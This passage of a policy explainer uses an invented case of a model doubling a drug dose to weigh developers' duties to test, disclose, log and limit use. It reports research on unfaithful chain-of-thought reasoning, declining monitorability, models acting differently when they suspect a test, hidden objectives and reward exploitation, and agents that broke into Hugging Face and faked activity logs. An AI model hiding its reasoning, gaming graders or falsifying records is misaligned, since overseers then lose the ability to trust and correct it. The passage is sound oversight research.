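In April the developer tests the model on 10,000 requests that people sent to its previous model. It finds no harmful answers and releases the new model. In June a user takes a double dose and goes to the hospital with internal bleeding.

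### What each duty would require

The nuclear rule on defects depends on what a responsible officer knows, so it would require nothing of this developer in April.

But suppose that on the sixth day an AI agent wrote in its log, "Merging adds quantities. Check units," and nobody read it. The FAA has proposed a list of those whose knowledge counts as the company's, and it probably does not include software. Under such wording, a company that gives more of its design work to AI would legally know less. A legislature could instead count everything in the company's files as known, but the company could then be punished for concealing facts that no person had read, since nine days of the agents' work might fill 80,000 pages.

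A version of section 105 for AI would require more in April. The developer would have to submit a safety assessment even if it suspected nothing, and disclose any change that materially altered it. The developer would probably list wrong doses as a danger and cite the clean tests as evidence that they are rare. It would have little reason to single out change 148, since tidier lists do not seem dangerous. It would also have no severe failure to report, because it would not anticipate one.

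Under the EU's AI Act, the developer must be able to give the AI Office its rationale for key design choices. It could truthfully write that AI agents chose the recipe by score. If another company builds a medical device on the model, the device's instructions must, from August 2028, cover "known or foreseeable" dangers. Dosing errors in general are foreseeable, but this particular one is much harder to foresee.

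A rule copied from drug labels would require a statement such as "The reasons for this model's answers are not known." The statement would be true in April but would not help the user with the receipt.

Under SB 53, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments in April. The hospital stay in June does not fit any of the law's four kinds of reportable incident. Even a death would qualify only if a mistake in a list counted as losing control of the model.

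| Duty | April, when nobody knows | June, after the hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rule on defects | Does not apply | Applies once a responsible officer has the information |
| Section 105, adapted for AI | Applies, but probably would not reveal the fault | The developer must disclose the discovery |
| EU rationale requirement | Applies, but "chosen by score" may be the whole answer | No new explanation; under the Code of Practice, a separate report of serious harm within 15 days |
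| Drug-label rule | Applies, but the statement is too general to help | The developer must add a warning; under a separate drug rule, a report within 15 days |
| SB 53 | Applies only to catastrophic risks | No incident report |

### The developer that prefers not to know

If a company has to disclose only what it knows, it has a reason not to look. Suppose an engineer had proposed testing the model on pharmacy receipts, and a manager had refused because the company would have to report anything it found. Prosecutors can sometimes prove a defendant's state of mind by showing *willful blindness*, which Just Security, an online law and policy journal, explains as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful.

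The doctrine is narrow. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Negligence or recklessness was not enough. The manager might meet this test if he believed the model probably got doses wrong, but not if he had only a vague worry. In the original example nobody suspected anything, so the doctrine would not apply.

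Civil courts can also ask what a careful company should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. That standard is harder to apply to frontier AI because so many of the experts work for the developers.

Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law works for AI behavior that nobody could have predicted. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) discusses Gabriel Weil's argument that it does not, because a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil favors strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. He found no case in which an AI developer had claimed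 in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict, and he thinks such a defense would invite punitive damages.

The injured user would also have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. If she argued that the developer should have run 20,000 tests instead of 10,000, it could answer that the extra tests would have raised the chance of finding the fault only from about 10% to 18%. Her stronger argument would be that it should have tested receipts. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax the proof of causation when strict rules would defeat a whole category of plausible claims. He also proposes a *malfunction doctrine*, which would let a jury find negligence from a model's clear violation of safety expectations alone, and a doubled dose of a blood thinner should count as such a violation.

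The threat of such lawsuits gives developers a reason to be careful, but also a reason not to investigate risks. Test results can help plaintiffs show that a company knew of a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Strict liability would not fully solve this, since evidence of blame could still increase what a company has to pay. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating risks before harm occurs.

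### What 10,000 clean tests prove

The rule of thumb for testing machine-learned aircraft components also applies here. It comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which *n* independent tests would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 10,000 tests, the 95% upper bound is about 3 in 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, the clean result still allows up to

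10,000,000 × 3 / 10,000 = 3,000 failures a day

This is an upper limit, so the true number could be much lower or even zero. In the invented case the true number is 100, and a model with that failure rate has about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

Many test sets are small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight public sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries would have a 73% chance of completing a well-known set of 313 prompts without a failure.

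The developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one failure a day. A large developer could afford to run that many conversations, which would cost $300,000 at one cent each. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it would take about three billion tests to show by sampling alone that a system meets aviation's one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures.

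Checking the answers is harder. Another program would have to grade most of them, and if it wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, people would have 30,000 false alarms to review. If it also accepted the merging of two medicines, it would pass the answers the tests were meant to catch.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tests resemble real use. In the example, the requests came from users of an older model that read photographs poorly, so few of them had sent receipts. Even a million such tests might miss the fault.
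- The tests are independent. If the 10,000 requests were 100 questions with 100 slight rewordings each, they might tell the developer little more than 100 tests would. The upper bound would then be closer to 3 in 100.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- The developer does not change the model or its instructions after testing.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, warns that test results may not carry over to real use if the prepared test situations differ from real ones, or if several attempts share a hidden cause.

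It is doubtful that current models behave the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The tool can be wrong, so these figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

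Developers can learn more from each test request by running it many times and measuring how often it produces a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the requests with the highest rates to predict the worst rate in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Such a forecast could have warned the developer if a few test requests had occasionally made the model merge two medicines. It would not help with kinds of request missing from the sample.

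### Finding the cause afterward

After the hospital stay, the developer can work backward from the harmful answer by editing the receipt, running the model again and seeing whether the mistake disappears.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of investigation. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, then edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior recurs. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

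Such investigations cost about $1 to $2 each and revealed some odd triggers. One model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", but kept it a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted", a comparison few testers would have thought to make.

The developer might identify the trigger within a day by removing the prices or the brand name from the receipt, and then warn users. The explanation could still be incomplete, as Karvonen and colleagues caution about their own results. They gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped the agent predict which edits would change the model's behavior.

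Finding the cause in training takes longer. The developer could train small models with and without change 148 and compare their lists. Anthropic worked in the other direction, from a behavior back to the training data, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The company's text-producing tool helped researchers find the data responsible.

Tracing the doubled doses to change 148 would show the developer what caused them. It would not recover a lost design rationale like those at old nuclear plants, because nobody ever had a reason for adding doses together. But the cause may be just as useful as a rationale to the engineer who has to fix the model.

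### Whether a model can explain itself

Asking the model for its reasons would be quicker. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is *faithful* if the written steps match the process that produced the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was correct. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a later test on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

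*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints, although models that reason at length were generally more faithful. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers changed details of a decision about releasing a system. Models' explanations sometimes left out details that had changed their decisions and emphasized others that had made little difference.

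Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the best evidence in favor of such explanations. They asked 18 models to make decisions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

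(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

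A developer therefore should not file a model's explanation as the design rationale without testing it. The explanation can still be a useful lead. If the model in the example wrote "combine duplicate medicines" before producing a list, a program monitoring its reasoning might catch the mistake. OpenAI has said its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have detected the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running.

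Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The model can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still readable. Penalizing a model during training for writing down bad intentions can make monitoring even harder, because the model may learn to hide them without changing what it does.

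Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly disclose five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture;
- how easily people can read the reasoning;
- how faithful it is;
- how much harmful behavior escapes the monitor;
- how much the reasoning helps, compared with watching the model's actions alone.

Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have disclosed all five items, but each has disclosed only some. Publicity alone may not prevent further decline, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting the problem.

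### Searching for a planted objective

If a model cannot reliably explain its behavior, an auditor might still discover its objective. Researchers test this by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it.

In the best-known test, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the model's objective was to exploit flaws in the programs that graded its answers. This led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditors had to find that objective. Three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, while a fourth that could only query the model did not.

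Anthropic later had AI agents try the same problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity were both important. In 2026 Anthropic also tested auditors that had no access to the training data.

| Auditors | Access | Success |
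|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | All three |
| One human team | Queries only | Failed |
| One AI agent | Chat, internal activity and training data | 13% |
| Many AI agents, with findings pooled | The same | 42% |
| Auditors with the text-producing tool | Internal activity, without training data | 12–15% |
| Auditors with other tools | Internal activity, without training data | Under 3% |

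In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cases. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator could make up to ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, its guesses included the right behavior 35.5% of the time. The most effective tool, which gave the model many varied passages to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The gain was much smaller for models trained on examples of the behavior than for models trained on documents describing it. It largely disappeared when the models trained on examples had also received the stronger training against confessing.

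These results support giving auditors access to training data, which in the example should include the graders and tasks that AI agents created. They do not show how often an audit would find an accidental fault. In these tests the auditors knew there was something to find, and the hidden behavior was often more general than a mistake triggered by two drug names and a price. But the researchers also trained many of the models to conceal their behavior, and the model in the example has no objective to hide.

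### What the agents' logs could show

The developer could also require its AI agents to record their design decisions. A good log would contain every change, the experiments that supported it, the alternatives considered, and the name of anyone who approved it. After the hospital stay, engineers could search for changes that affected lists, find change 148 quickly and test it. They would also find any unread note about units.

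The log would show that the agents kept change 148 because it raised the score. None of the 4,000 experiments tested whether the change doubled doses, so the log would not show that it did. The fault might also result from several changes that are harmful only in combination. Even if an agent had written a longer explanation, the experiments on stated reasoning suggest that the explanation might not give the real reason for the choice.

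Logs can also show how much people checked. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how often people review or intervene in AI research tasks, and the share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. If 212 changes passed with one approval of a two-page summary, a regulator would learn something important about the developer's process, even without knowing about warfarin.

A separate program that the agents cannot alter should keep the log, because the agents in the Hugging Face break-in reportedly faked some of their activity records. The developer should also keep the exact weights, graders and instructions it used, so that investigators can repeat the agents' experiments rather than having to trust the log.

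### The candidate duties

A *duty to investigate* would be the most likely to reveal the fault before anyone was hurt. Nobody can list every behavior of a general-purpose model, but a law can specify harms and require evidence about them. For example, it could require a developer to estimate how often its model gives a wrong dose, using a sample of requests like those users send, and to explain how it chose the sample.

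The duty should continue after release, when the developer no longer has to guess what people will ask. If the developer had sampled 10,000 uses a day at random, it would have come across a doubled dose about once every ten days. With an accurate grader and permission to check the conversations, it would probably have found the fault before June.

Developers could easily meet a *duty to state what is not understood* with boilerplate, repeating the same sentence in every report, as drug companies can on their labels. Lawmakers could instead require them to list specific gaps, such as the kinds of request they did not test, the unexpected behaviors they could not explain, and the number of recipe changes that no person examined. An entry such as "We did not test photographs of receipts" would alert a company planning to build an expense-tracking app. Regulators could also compare entries across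 releases and question any that never changed.

A *duty to keep design logs* would mainly help after something had gone wrong. Logging would probably need to be mandatory, because a company worried about lawsuits has a reason not to keep detailed records of its mistakes. Storing the logs is cheap compared with training, but protecting trade secrets and helping investigators find what matters would take more work.

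A *duty to report changes and incidents* could alert the developer's customers and its competitors. Testing whether each change is "material" would work badly here, because nobody could tell that change 148 mattered. Requiring the developer to repeat its safety tests for every new version would be safer. For incidents, the drug rule is a better model than SB 53 because it covers serious, unexpected harm even when nobody has established the cause. If someone reported one in every 1,000 wrong lists, the developer would receive a report about every ten days. Limiting the duty to serious harm would keep the number of reports manageable but leave out near misses.

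Reporting rules can have drawbacks even when they work. Some participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop said that AI companies were already willing to share information informally with government agencies. Strict legal duties could give the companies' lawyers more control over what the companies share and lock in questions that soon become outdated. A law could reduce these problems by letting an agency update the questions and keeping informal channels open.

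### Keeping unexplained models out of critical uses

The strictest candidate is a *duty to limit use* until the developer has adequate evidence. Without it, a developer could meet the other four duties and still release a model it barely understood. People disagree about what evidence is adequate, and in particular whether test results can ever replace an explanation.

Those who would bar unexplained models from critical uses can point to how far testing falls short of actual use. A clean result from 10,000 tests still allows 3,000 failures a day, and the number could be higher if the model meets a new kind of request or behaves differently when it detects a test. An explanation could help people predict what the model would do in situations they had not tested. Every copy of the model also shares the same fault, so a hospital cannot protect itself by asking a second copy, and an attacker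 who finds an input that triggers the fault can use it everywhere. Compensation cannot be relied on for the worst failures, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. On this view, because the developer profits from releasing the model, it should have to show that the model is safe, as the maker of an aircraft component must.

Those who accept behavioral evidence argue that people already trust many things they cannot explain, such as the drug lithium. Ramakrishnan notes that courts judge human mistakes without understanding the neuroscience behind them. An explanation can also be wrong, as Boeing's reasoning about MCAS was. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems statistically and says regulators must openly accept a small chance that the true failure rate is above the certified limit.

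They can also point out that barring a model does not eliminate mistakes. Suppose that 200,000 of the 10 million daily uses are medicine lists, and the model gets 100 of them wrong. If people copying the lists by hand would get one in 500 wrong, a ban would mean 400 wrong lists a day instead of 100. It would also delay any benefits until scientists could explain the model, which might take many years.

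The comparison of averages is persuasive when mistakes are limited and someone can measure both rates, but less so when one failure could kill thousands of people, because no average over past uses would reveal that risk in time. It also matters whether a separate check can catch the mistake. For medicine lists, engineers could write a short conventional program that blocks any dose not printed on the receipt. They could verify the program by ordinary methods, and it would stop "10 mg" without anyone having to understand the model. They have no equally simple check for a training recipe, where the fault in this example began.
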